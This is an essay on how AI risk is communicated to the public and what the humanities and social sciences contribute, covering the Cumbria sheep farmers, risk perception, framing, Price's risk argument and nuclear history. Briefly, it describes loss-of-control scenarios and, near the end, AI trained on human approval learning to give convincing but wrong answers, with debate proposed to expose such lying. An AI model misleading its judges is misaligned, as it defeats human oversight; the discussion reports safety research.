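# Communicating AI risk to the public and the role of the humanities and social sciences

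## What risk communication is and how its success is measured

Risk communication is the exchange of information and opinion about hazards among the people who study, manage or live with them. Public bodies and companies have communicated the risks of radon, pesticides, toxic waste and nuclear power for decades. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some company executives have tried to do the same for artificial intelligence through open letters, books, videos and interviews. They disagree about which dangers the public most needs to hear about. They also mean different things by a successful message, which causes a good deal of confusion.

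### Existential risk and immediate harms

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes one route, "loss of control", in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as bias, fraud, job loss and harm to children. In one kind of fraud, a scammer clones a daughter's voice to ask her father for money. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its summary of the report that many tools for such fakes cost little or nothing, need no technical skill and leave the user anonymous.

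The difference matters to communicators because anyone can count and interview the victims of fraud, but nobody can do that for extinction. Communicators warning about existential risk have to persuade people that something unprecedented could happen. People already believe that voice-cloning scams happen, so communicators mostly have to persuade them that the scams deserve more of their attention.

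Warnings about existential risk usually come from people in AI safety research, and some heads of AI companies have joined them. In 2023, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*). In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote online that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Pentagon rejected this warning, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar warnings from others in the industry.

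Researchers in AI ethics usually speak for people affected by immediate harms, as do many journalists and activists. Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe when the damage is already visible. Some in this group also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present victims, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.

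AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom collaborate or engage with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 papers from both fields and used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field; 95.4% were classed as disengaged. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same field. The fields are less separate than those figures suggest, since 51% of researchers with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's set had work that matched keywords from both. Such counts also depend on how the fields are defined. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which also sorts papers this way, notes that its definitions assign most work on social bias in language models to ethics before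 any papers are counted.

### The deficit model and the sheep farmers of Cumbria

When the public is unmoved by a warning, or afraid of something experts consider safe, experts often assume that people lack knowledge and that more information will bring them into agreement. Social scientists call this view the deficit model. It is understandable and sometimes correct, but a famous case from sheep farming suggests that it is not a full explanation.

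In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the uplands of Britain. Scientists and political leaders called the effects negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria in north-west England, and scientists assured farmers that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks, the government extended it indefinitely. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the British sociologist Brian Wynne used long interviews with the hill farmers to explain why so many of them stopped believing the scientists.

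Part of the answer is that the scientists were wrong. They had based their model of caesium on clay soils, which bind the element so that plants cannot absorb it. The Cumbrian fells are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so plants absorbed it, sheep ate the plants, and the cycle repeated. The scientists took two years to discover this, and meanwhile kept advising farmers to hold on to their lambs because levels would soon fall. Farmers who followed the advice ran short of grass, and some lost their compensation.

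The farmers also knew things that the scientists did not ask about. One team spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on test plots and fenced sheep in to measure its effect. Farmers told them that sheep used to open fell would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The team went ahead, then quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. One official expected contamination to drop once the sheep were eating bought-in fodder such as straw, but a farmer told the interviewers he had never heard of a sheep that would eat straw.

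A 1957 reactor fire at the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex had also spread radioactive material over roughly the same hills, and the authorities had kept the details secret. Scientists now insisted that the new contamination came from Chernobyl, citing the ratio of two caesium isotopes. When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted this, many talked about the 1957 fire. The interviewers did not at first recognise this as an answer, but the farmers were judging the claim by the record of the institutions behind it. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. This partly confirmed the farmers' suspicion, though it did not prove the deliberate cover-up that several of them alleged.

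More leaflets about caesium would not have solved these problems. Wynne listed the criteria the farmers used to judge expert advice, including whether its predictions came true, whether the experts took account of what other people knew, whether they admitted mistakes, and who employed them. These are sensible criteria for judging any adviser. The study covers only one trade in one district, so it does not measure how often distrust forms in this way. But it does show that well-informed people can reject an expert message for good reasons, so the deficit model does not hold as a general rule.

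The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a report by advisers to the US government, later broadened the objection, giving four reasons to drop the model. The science on a disputed question is seldom settled. People usually hear about it through the media and interested organisations rather than directly from scientists, and they consider how much they trust each source. They act on values as well as facts, so knowledge alone often does not lead to action. And a message that suits one audience may fail with another.

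Knowledge of science does have a weak link with attitudes towards it. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed a survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries and found that people who knew more about science viewed it more favourably in every country except Morocco. A person one standard deviation higher on the knowledge score was about 0.16 of a standard deviation more favourable to science, after adjusting for age, income, schooling and similar factors. The knowledge score was also crude, because one of its three questions was whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine.

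Nuclear power experts who held the deficit model typically wanted to calm a frightened public. Those who warn of extinction from AI want the public to be more frightened, but they can just as easily assume that presenting the facts will be enough. Scientists in general often make this assumption. *Scientists’ deficit perception of the public impedes their behavioral intentions* cites research in which scientists named informing the public and defending science from misinformation as their main aims in public engagement, and ranked building trust and tailoring messages last.

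### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues studied what lay people mean when they call something risky. They asked members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, and a panel of professional risk assessors to rate the riskiness of thirty activities and technologies, from handguns to food colouring. The League members ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The researchers then compared the ratings with the best technical estimates of yearly deaths, which they could find for twenty-five of the thirty. The experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, but the lay ratings did so much less.

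Lay people called nuclear power the riskiest item on the list even though they estimated that it kills very few people in an average year, so ignorance of the death toll does not explain the gap. Nuclear power stood out because of two qualities that made hazards seem riskier to them. One was dread, which went with catastrophic potential and a lack of control. The other was unfamiliarity, which meant that a hazard was new, invisible, or poorly understood by science.

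Expected deaths are the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability. A hazard that kills 100 people every year and a hazard with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing a million both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. An expert who goes by that figure alone will rate them equal. Most people do not, and they are not obviously mistaken, because a society can recover more easily from 100 deaths a year than from a million at once. The National Academies' *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) accepted that any judgment about which risks are acceptable should consider whether people choose their exposure and how much they dread the consequences.

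*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies Slovic's scheme to AI and places it high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, in contrast to the familiar hazard of road traffic. By that reasoning, a message about extinction should greatly alarm people. However, people in Slovic's studies rated hazards that the researchers presented to them, so the studies don't show how often anyone thinks about those hazards unprompted.

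### Framing, and five things a message can change

The 1989 National Academies committee also changed the definition of success. It called risk communication successful to the extent that it raises understanding and leaves people satisfied that they are adequately informed, within the limits of available knowledge. Many communicators instead count a message as successful when the audience comes to agree with them. By the committee's definition, a message can succeed and leave the audience as divided as before, since people with different interests and values may understand a risk equally well and want different things done about it. The 2017 committee was more permissive. Its five goals for communicating science, which range from sharing the excitement of a discovery to hearing what diverse groups think, include influencing opinions, behaviour and policy preferences where the evidence is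 clear. It added that scientists disagree about how far they should try to influence people in this way.

Most people who write messages about AI risk want to influence someone, and their main tool is framing, which means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress. For example, a campaigner for a law that licenses powerful AI systems can argue for the same law by talking about lost jobs, children, or extinction. To find out which frame works best, the campaigner must first decide what it is supposed to change. There are at least five possibilities: belief about how likely the danger is, worry about it, support for a policy, action, and salience, which is how high people rank an issue among all the issues they care about. Salience differs from worry because a person who tells a pollster they are "very worried" about AI may rarely think about it otherwise.

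An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a thousand adults watch a short video in which an engineer explains how an AI system might escape human control.

| Outcome | What the researcher asks or records | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about likelihood | Chance that AI causes human extinction this century (median answer) | 5% | 15% |
| Worry | How worried are you about this, from 0 to 10? (average) | 4.1 | 5.6 |
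| Support for a policy | Should the government license the most powerful AI systems? (share saying yes) | 71% | 72% |
| Salience | What is the most important problem facing the country? (share naming AI) | 2% | 2% |
| Action | Wrote to a representative about AI in the past month | 1 person | 3 people |

The video tripled viewers' median estimate of the danger but barely changed support for the law, because most viewers already favoured licensing for some other reason, perhaps fraud. The issue's salience did not change either, because viewers still had rent and hospital waiting lists to worry about. Its makers could truthfully call the video a great success or a waste of money, depending on which result they reported. Communication can also prompt action without changing beliefs. An email with a petition link, sent to people who are already convinced, can produce thousands of signatures.

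Researchers do not always measure the outcomes separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) usefully measures perceived risk separately from support for slowing AI development and support for banning advanced AI. But its risk score averages four items, each rated from 1 to 7. Only one concerns human extinction, and the others cover harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. Someone who answers 7 on extinction and 1 on personal harm can get the same score as someone who gives the reverse answers.

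### What each kind of study can show

Pollsters ask a sample of people the same questions to estimate how common each answer is in the wider population. With a random sample of 1,000, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Polls are well suited to finding out how many people worry about AI or where it ranks among other issues, and repeated polls reveal trends. But a poll cannot show that a message caused an opinion, however large the sample. The survey that Sturgis and colleagues used had 149,014 respondents, yet it cannot show whether knowledge makes people like science or whether people who like science learn more about it. Polls can also obscure divided views. Many Cumbrian farmers privately blamed Sellafield but had relatives who worked there and would not say so in public, and Wynne thought an efficient attitude survey would have recorded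 them as "don't know".

To learn about causes, researchers run survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to different messages and then compare their answers. In the invented case, they would show the video to 500 people and an unrelated film to another 500. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the video. With groups of this size, the difference on a yes-or-no question would have to be roughly six percentage points, and detecting smaller effects would take many more people. These experiments are also artificial, because respondents see a message they might scroll past at home, usually answer within minutes, and hear no opposing reply. An effect measured under these conditions may disappear within a week.

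A before-and-after study questions the same people before and after a message, with no comparison group. It is cheap and often the only practical choice at a live event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that among people at a Harvard talk, the median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Little else could have changed their estimates in one evening, so the talk very probably did. But some of them may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted, and an audience whose median estimate starts at 50% has little in common with the general public. When the two rounds of questions are weeks apart, other events are more likely to affect the answers. Coxon's resignation thread drew 24 million views in September 2026, and any study that ran across that week would have picked up its effect along with that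 of the message.

Campaigners with twenty draft messages and a small budget often use message ranking. In one version, maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), respondents see a handful of messages, pick the most and least compelling, and repeat this with different sets. In its simplest form, a message's score is its "most" picks minus its "least" picks, divided by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 400 times and received 180 "most" picks and 40 "least" picks scores 0.35. The method sorts a long list well because people find it easier to choose between messages than to rate each one. But the scores are only relative, so one message will come first even if all twenty are weak. Respondents may also find a message compelling because they already believe it, so their picks are a poor guide to what would change their minds.

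The four methods above all depend on what people tell a researcher. Field observation records what people do after a real campaign, book or news story reaches them, such as signing a petition, donating, attending an event or calling a representative. It provides the most direct evidence about action, under real conditions where messages compete for attention. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, counted almost 65,000 signatures on an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Signing is a real action, but the signers selected themselves, and the total does not show how many had already held the view for years or how many other people read the statement and did not sign. Field observation gives stronger evidence when a campaign happens to reach some towns months before others,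 because the towns reached later serve as a rough comparison group.

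## Arguments that philosophy, history and sociology are needed

It took a sociologist to find out why Cumbrian farmers had stopped believing the radiation scientists. Many scholars now argue that AI needs people with that kind of training, but they have three different jobs in mind: helping to build AI, studying its effects on society, and explaining its risks to the public. An argument for one job may not support the others. For example, a sociologist who can discover why a hospital's software fails its poorer patients may still be bad at explaining the problem to the public.

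### Building AI, studying it and explaining it

Much of the writing is about how AI is built. In *AI's social sciences deficit* (2019), Sloane and Moss urged AI engineers to draw on a broad range of social sciences, including those that use qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. The data scientist Lucija Gregov, quoted in the University of Michigan's *AI for Humanity*, says that safe AI needs philosophers, psychologists and sociologists because they study humans. The Edinburgh Futures Institute makes a similar case for Doing AI Differently, a programme in which humanities scholars would work with engineers on design.

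In *Four Compelling Reasons to Urgently Integrate AI Development With Humanities*, Chadès, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue that collaboration between the two fields makes AI projects more socially legitimate and more credible, ensures that they have a meaningful impact, and builds capability. The 16 researchers come from AI and from the humanities, social and economic sciences. David Douglas, a co-author, explains that collaboration builds the capability of social scientists and humanities scholars as well as AI developers.

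Legitimacy and credibility are the reasons most closely related to public communication. They are also the easiest to abuse, because a project can gain either one by looking better without becoming better. The list describes what people who already collaborate hope to gain from collaborating, but it doesn't show whether they gained it.

Other scholars focus more on what AI does once people use it. In *Field Theory* (2026), the sociologist Alondra Nelson argues that social scientists must study AI systems as objects in their own right and return to older theories of how technology and social order shape each other. Nelson points out that earlier technological upheavals required "sense-making" as well as description. Max Weber, for instance, tried to explain how industrial capitalism had changed who held authority and why people accepted it. In *Humanities cuts leave us defenceless in the age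 of AI* (2026), Piotrowska asks how AI systems behave over time and what that reveals about the people who respond to them. Piotrowska thinks engineers cannot answer these questions alone, yet British universities are closing or narrowing the departments that could help.

Far fewer authors make the case for explaining risks to the public. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a policy brief by Oduro and Kneese for the research institute Data & Society, is mainly about how governments should assess AI. But Oduro and Kneese also want agencies to hire people who can mediate between technical experts and the public, an idea they take from guidance by the US standards agency, NIST. The philosopher Huw Price comes closer to the subject by criticizing how respected institutions talk about AI risk in public.

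### How improbable a disaster must be before we can ignore it

In 2023, an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the editors had overlooked an elementary rule of risk management. The worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price thinks educated people miss this rule partly because it has no slogan, and proposes "big bang, low bar" as the equivalent of "correlation is not causation", which every science journalist knows and can hold others to.

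Price gives no numerical example of the rule, but a simple one shows how it works. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. The expected toll is 8 billion divided by 10,000, or 800,000 deaths, even though most of us would find those odds reassuring in almost any other setting. A government that would act on a hazard certain to kill 800,000 people needs a reason for ignoring this one.

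By the same arithmetic, the probability needed to justify an investigation falls as the possible death toll rises. If a government decides to investigate any hazard with an expected toll of at least 100 deaths, it should investigate when the probability is at least 100 divided by the number of people who would die.

| Deaths if the disaster happens | Probability at which the expected toll reaches 100 |
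|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 million |

Price's own comparison is with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who contributed to the official inquiry, asked NASA's engineers and got estimates of about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even at that level, the expected number of deaths from a threat to all 8 billion people would be 800. The comparison with aviation is loose, though, because airlines repeat flights millions of times and it is not obvious what would count as one "flight" of AI.

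Price also argues that the two sides of the debate carry different burdens of proof, and borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can kill the patient. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. With extinction, wrongly dismissing the danger is by far the worse mistake. So anyone who dismisses the risk must be close to certain, and must allow for the chance that they are wrong, while anyone who raises it only has to show that its probability is not negligible.

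An obvious objection is that this would let people justify anything. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet, threatening to use magic to kill a quadrillion people if you refuse. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, but that still makes 1,000 expected deaths, so you should hand over the wallet. If you become more sceptical, he can name a bigger number. Anyone could block a new technology in the same way, by inventing a large enough disaster and giving it a tiny probability.

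Price grants that this is a reasonable point but answers that we have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. The mugger has no relevant expertise, whereas many leading AI scientists do, and the probabilities they give are far from tiny. This seems to me an adequate answer to the mugger, but it makes the argument depend on the experts rather than the arithmetic, and nobody can check their estimates for an unprecedented event against a record. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Decision-makers often have to use rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

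The rule is more useful for deciding which risks to take seriously than for deciding how to respond to them. Anyone deciding whether to halt AI development, for example, would also have to consider what would be lost, including any lives that AI might have saved in medicine. The rule is therefore a strong argument for research, monitoring and public discussion, but a weaker one for any particular law. It also doesn't justify neglecting immediate harms. Price wants one community to work on both kinds of risk and calls the recent polarisation an unnecessary distraction.

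The argument appeals to communicators because it lets them be honest about uncertainty. They only have to persuade an audience that the chance of catastrophe is too high to ignore, not that catastrophe is likely. Price offers no evidence on whether audiences find this convincing.

### What the history of nuclear fear can teach

Scientists have warned the public about the end of civilisation before. According to Inkstick, scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, were campaigning for world government control of nuclear energy even before the first test in July 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run their laboratory, later spoke publicly about the need to contain the technology. Despite having as much prestige as any scientists have ever had, they did not get what they asked for. *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, published in Scientific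 American, says that geopolitical fear prevailed.

The public was uneasy in those years, but the historian Spencer Weart wrote that people "did not fear anything specific or immediate" and simply felt that the ground had fallen away (quoted in Stanford University Press's *Chapter 1 Excerpt for Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*).

That changed in the mid-1950s. In *Fallout*, the historian Paul Boyer (1998) describes how, from the American Bravo tests of 1954 onwards, the public gradually learned that hydrogen bomb tests were scattering radioactive strontium 90 around the world. It fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and it turned up in mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Federal officials played down the danger, but scientists warned about it, newspapers reported the warnings and activist groups organised in response. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty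 that confined their nuclear tests to underground sites. Boyer thinks public fear was crucial in creating the pressure for the treaty.

The campaign against nuclear fallout may have succeeded where the atomic scientists failed because fallout had reached people's milk. If so, anyone warning about AI should start with a harm the audience can already see. But the campaign also asked less of governments, which could explain its success equally well. The atomic scientists wanted governments to hand over control of the most powerful weapon in the world, while the campaigners against fallout got a treaty that let the same governments keep testing underground. We cannot rerun the 1950s with a vaguer fear or a more ambitious treaty to see which difference mattered.

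The aftermath of the 1963 treaty should worry campaigners more. Public attention to nuclear weapons faded, and Vietnam and Watergate filled the headlines while both superpowers' arsenals kept growing. Fear surged again in the early 1980s with the campaign for a nuclear freeze and a wave of films and television programmes, including *The Day After*. President Reagan then undercut the campaign in 1983 by proposing a defence against missiles. Boyer identifies three such surges, the first just after Hiroshima, and they did not follow the number of warheads. The treaty had dealt with the fallout that parents could find in their children's teeth, and much of the public attention went with it. A campaign on AI that won a popular law against voice cloning or chatbots for children could lose public attention in the same way.

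Sceptics draw on history too. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other predicted catastrophes that never happened, and treats the warnings about AI as more of the same. One of its examples is a pundit's 2019 forecast that another pandemic would quickly claim tens of millions of lives, whereas Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. This is a strange choice because, although the pundit got the number wrong, a pandemic did follow almost at once, and any government that had listened would have been better prepared.

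The list still has some force, because if most predicted catastrophes don't happen, that is a reason to think the next one is less likely. But the doctors in Price's emergency room also see far more false alarms than heart attacks, and they still examine the next patient with chest pain. A list of past alarms is also biased, since nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of extinction. And people have prevented some disasters by listening to warnings.

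Nuclear history is a poor guide to AI in at least one respect. By the time most people heard of the atomic bomb, it had destroyed a city, and scientists could later measure strontium 90 in milk. People who warn of extinction from AI have no similar disaster to point to and nothing comparable to measure, so they are asking for more trust than nuclear scientists needed.

### Harm depends on institutions

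Price treats the *Challenger* disaster as a case of people ignoring an unlikely catastrophe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same launch and found what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept a fault as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses her work in a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters.

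The engineers who worked on the shuttle's booster rockets already understood risk management. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers six months before the launch that the rubber seals could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours against going ahead. Their managers at first agreed with them, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. Boisjoly understood "big bang, low bar", but he didn't have the power to stop the launch.

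Sociologists and safety researchers ask who can act on a warning, as well as whether it is true. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this question to the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by 96 experts. Dobbe objects that the report defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and defines a system as models plus components such as filters and interfaces, leaving out the people who use it. Dobbe argues that this confuses reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers intended, which engineers can test in a model, but safety also depends on everything around the model.

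Dobbe uses two examples to show that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to be safe enough. An extremely accurate facial recognition system can, because of its accuracy, help an oppressive official single out a minority. A weather model used in aviation can be wrong quite often without endangering anyone, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe credits the experts with recognising the need for a broader approach, but says they left it out of their executive summary and recommendations.

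Real failures support this argument. Oduro and Kneese cite official investigations of two crashes involving autonomous vehicles. Both vehicles had appropriate technical safety features, but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to. Kroll and colleagues describe a program that hospitals used to identify patients who needed extra care. Its developers used past spending to measure how ill patients were. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about racial bias but still missed it. Someone who studied how Americans get and pay for health care would have been more likely to spot it.

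After an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Communicators should explain the whole system's failure, because a public that hears only about a careless driver will ask for more careful drivers instead of asking why the company relied on a bored human to catch mistakes at a moment's notice.

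Kroll and colleagues go further and reject all questions about existential risk from future AI, partly because they think such questions draw attention away from real systems. The disasters they discuss do not support that conclusion. Safety researchers learn mostly from accidents that have happened, which tells them little about how likely an unprecedented one is. But these disasters are still very relevant to existential risk. If people ever lost control of an AI system, it would probably happen inside an organisation with a tight schedule, a close competitor and an engineer whose warning nobody was required to follow. I therefore think the study of organisations is useful to both sides of this argument.

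### Who counts as an expert

Price advises us to listen to experts, "insofar as you can tell who they are", and a good deal of sociology is about how people judge who is an expert.

The essay *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) takes up the question by discussing a book of the same name by the historian of science Benjamin Wilson. Wilson describes Cold War scientists who advised the government, argued for arms control in public and worked for weapons makers in private. Two of them, the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, became models for later generations of independent scientists after they criticised a weapon system in *Scientific American* in 1968. According to Wilson, their first draft supported the weapon, and the magazine's editors steered them to the opposite view. The younger scientists who admired them did not know that both had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

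Matias draws two lessons for AI. The first is to be suspicious of words that can mean whatever the speaker needs, such as "stability" in the nuclear age and perhaps "safety" or "alignment" today. The second is to ask how insiders got their knowledge and who benefits from what they say. Such questions matter most for dangers that nobody has yet seen, because policymakers then have little except expert forecasts to rely on. Matias wonders whether well-funded people who tell apocalyptic stories about AI want the kind of money and influence that nuclear experts once had. He acknowledges that his own call for independent testing of AI is also an argument about who should get paid.

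Price would be wary of this, because he warns that attacking the motives of an unwelcome messenger is one of the most common ways to ignore a warning. He criticises *Nature*'s editors for suggesting that talk of doomsday suits technology firms. But he accepts that motives matter when they bear on the credibility of the advice. Wynne's farmers took a similar view when they asked who employed the scientists. The sensible course is to check the interests and then assess the argument anyway, because people whose motives are questioned can still be right, as Bethe and Garwin may have been about the weapon.

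Sloane and Moss observed that technologists increasingly turn to social scientists for help with harmful or biased AI, but tend to want only quantitative researchers. In NYU's (2019) summary of their argument, qualitative researchers acknowledge the biases they bring to their work, while the quantitative approach leaves out the people who develop AI. The first point is a little unfair to statisticians, many of whom spend their careers studying bias, but quantitative methods alone would not have explained the Cumbria case.

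Oduro and Kneese would also involve people outside universities. They describe large studies in which researchers, working with community organisations and the US housing department, exposed unfair treatment of Black home buyers and tenants. They want similar methods used to study the algorithms that now help decide who gets a home. Like the farmers who knew about sheep, people who have been refused a flat know things about the system that its designers do not.

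### Emily Bender's case for refusal

Nearly all of these authors want a partnership with the people who build AI, but the linguist Emily Bender does not. In a February 2026 lecture to humanities scholars, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender urged them to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and research, and said that each refusal makes the next one easier.

AI developers like to consult "domain experts", for example in law or medicine. Bender says that even when this sounds respectful, it rests on a "logic of domains", which treats computer science as general and objective and every other field as a local speciality. Bender sees knowing how to automate things as one kind of expertise among many. A scholar who joins a project as its domain expert has already accepted a junior position. Bender also asks universities to resist the wider ranking of disciplines that puts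 science and engineering on top.

The other part is about how AI changes the way we see people. Bender argues that when companies describe computers as brains, they make the human mind seem simpler, and the computer wiser, than they really are. They also hide human work, such as labeling training data, and encourage the idea that only the text matters. In Bender's view, meaning comes from people trying to understand each other. Someone who asks whether it is raining and hears "yes" still has to work out whether the speaker is advising them to take an umbrella. Humanities scholars should show the public what this kind of understanding involves.

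Refusal is thus also a form of public communication, and Bender's lecture helps readers practice it by giving them questions to ask about an AI product: what its input and output are, whether the input contains enough information to produce an accurate answer, where the training data came from, how the company treated its data workers, and who benefits if people assume the output is right. These are good questions, and a reader does not need a computer science degree to ask them.

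Bender is much less convincing on the technology. In the lecture, Bender tells scholars that they are inundated with AI because of enormous investment and "not because of tech advances". This was already wrong when Bender said it. AI systems have advanced greatly, and listeners who believed otherwise would be poorly equipped to judge a warning about what more powerful ones might do. Bender's objections to the exploitation of workers and to the ranking of disciplines do not depend on this claim.

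Other humanities scholars disagree with Bender's approach. Piotrowska objects that when academics call language models "just statistics", they make anyone who studies the models' effects on users look naive or unstable. Bender would worry that such interest makes the models seem more impressive than they are. A newspaper that asks a humanities scholar to comment on AI could therefore get opposite answers, depending on whom it asks.

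### Technical ignorance, public relations and missing evidence

The dispute over what language models are raises the question of whether philosophers and sociologists know enough about AI. Some universities see a gap. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* calls AI literacy crucial for philosophers who want to guide the development of models, and describes a nine-week summer programme that teaches graduate students the philosophy of AI and computation. Oduro and Kneese, by contrast, want governments to advertise some jobs that require no technical expertise.

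Both can be right because different jobs require different knowledge. A sociologist can interview nurses about a diagnostic tool without knowing how to train one. Price's rule for treating an estimate of extinction risk holds whether or not Price could write code, but we cannot derive the estimate from it. A scholar who tells the public what AI can or cannot do needs to know the current systems well. Engineers who predict how the public will react to a warning need to understand people equally well, and the scientists who fenced in the Cumbrian sheep went wrong because they lacked that understanding.

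A more cynical objection is that companies will use these scholars as public relations. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind, and reports growing suspicion of "ethics-washing", in which a firm hires philosophers to look responsible. Even philosophers who can work freely ultimately answer to investors. The philosopher Oisín Keohane told *The Irish Times* that anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee of ethical AI is overselling it, according to the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026). He also said the question is no longer merely academic, since Anthropic had refused to let the US government use its model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. We cannot tell from that refusal whether a philosopher had any part in it.

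Kroll and colleagues cite a study in which a sociologist was particularly valuable as a critic of an engineering project. They also cite experiments on group decisions in which an appointed devil's advocate made little difference when the dissent was insincere or the others saw it as a formality. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Without these, the company appears to be scrutinised but does not change what it does. These conditions are a better test than the number of philosophers a company employs, and an outsider can reasonably ask any firm that advertises its philosophers for examples of what they have stopped.

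The most serious objection, at least for public communication, is that hardly anyone has checked whether these scholars help. Oduro and Kneese say that early research shows much better outcomes when developers adopt sociotechnical approaches, which treat an AI system together with the people and organisations around it. But the works they cite are about search engines, the surveillance of truckers and the ethics of handing tasks to machines, not about whether the public understands AI risk any better. Wynne and Vaughan explained failures after the event, which is easier than preventing them. Surveys such as *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) collect the views of researchers in AI safety and ethics, not of the public.

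None of those who argue for involving these disciplines reports having directly tested whether it helps, though a test would not be difficult. A team of engineers could write a short talk on AI risk, and a team of engineers, a historian and a sociologist could write another on the same facts. Researchers would randomly assign a few thousand people to hear one of the talks, then ask what they had understood, whether they felt adequately informed and, a month later, how much they remembered.

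## How far these disciplines take part in AI safety work

In 2019, two researchers at OpenAI publicly asked social scientists to join them in AI safety, to run experiments rather than to help explain risks to the public. The experiments would test whether people can tell when an AI system is misleading them, because one plan for making AI safe would fail if people could not.

### What Irving and Askell wanted to test

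*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) starts from a common way of training AI, in which developers ask people many questions about which answers or actions are better, then train the system to match their judgments. But people have biases, gaps in their knowledge and limited time, so a system that learns from their approval may learn to give answers that sound right but are wrong. Better software alone will not solve this, because the human judgments are part of the problem.

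One proposed remedy was debate, which *AI safety via debate* (2018) had already set out. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. In Irving and Askell's example, somebody asks where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska while the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks, and Bali wins. The judge might never have thought of the passport but can easily follow the exchange. The hope is that lying will be a losing strategy, because an honest opponent can expose the lie.

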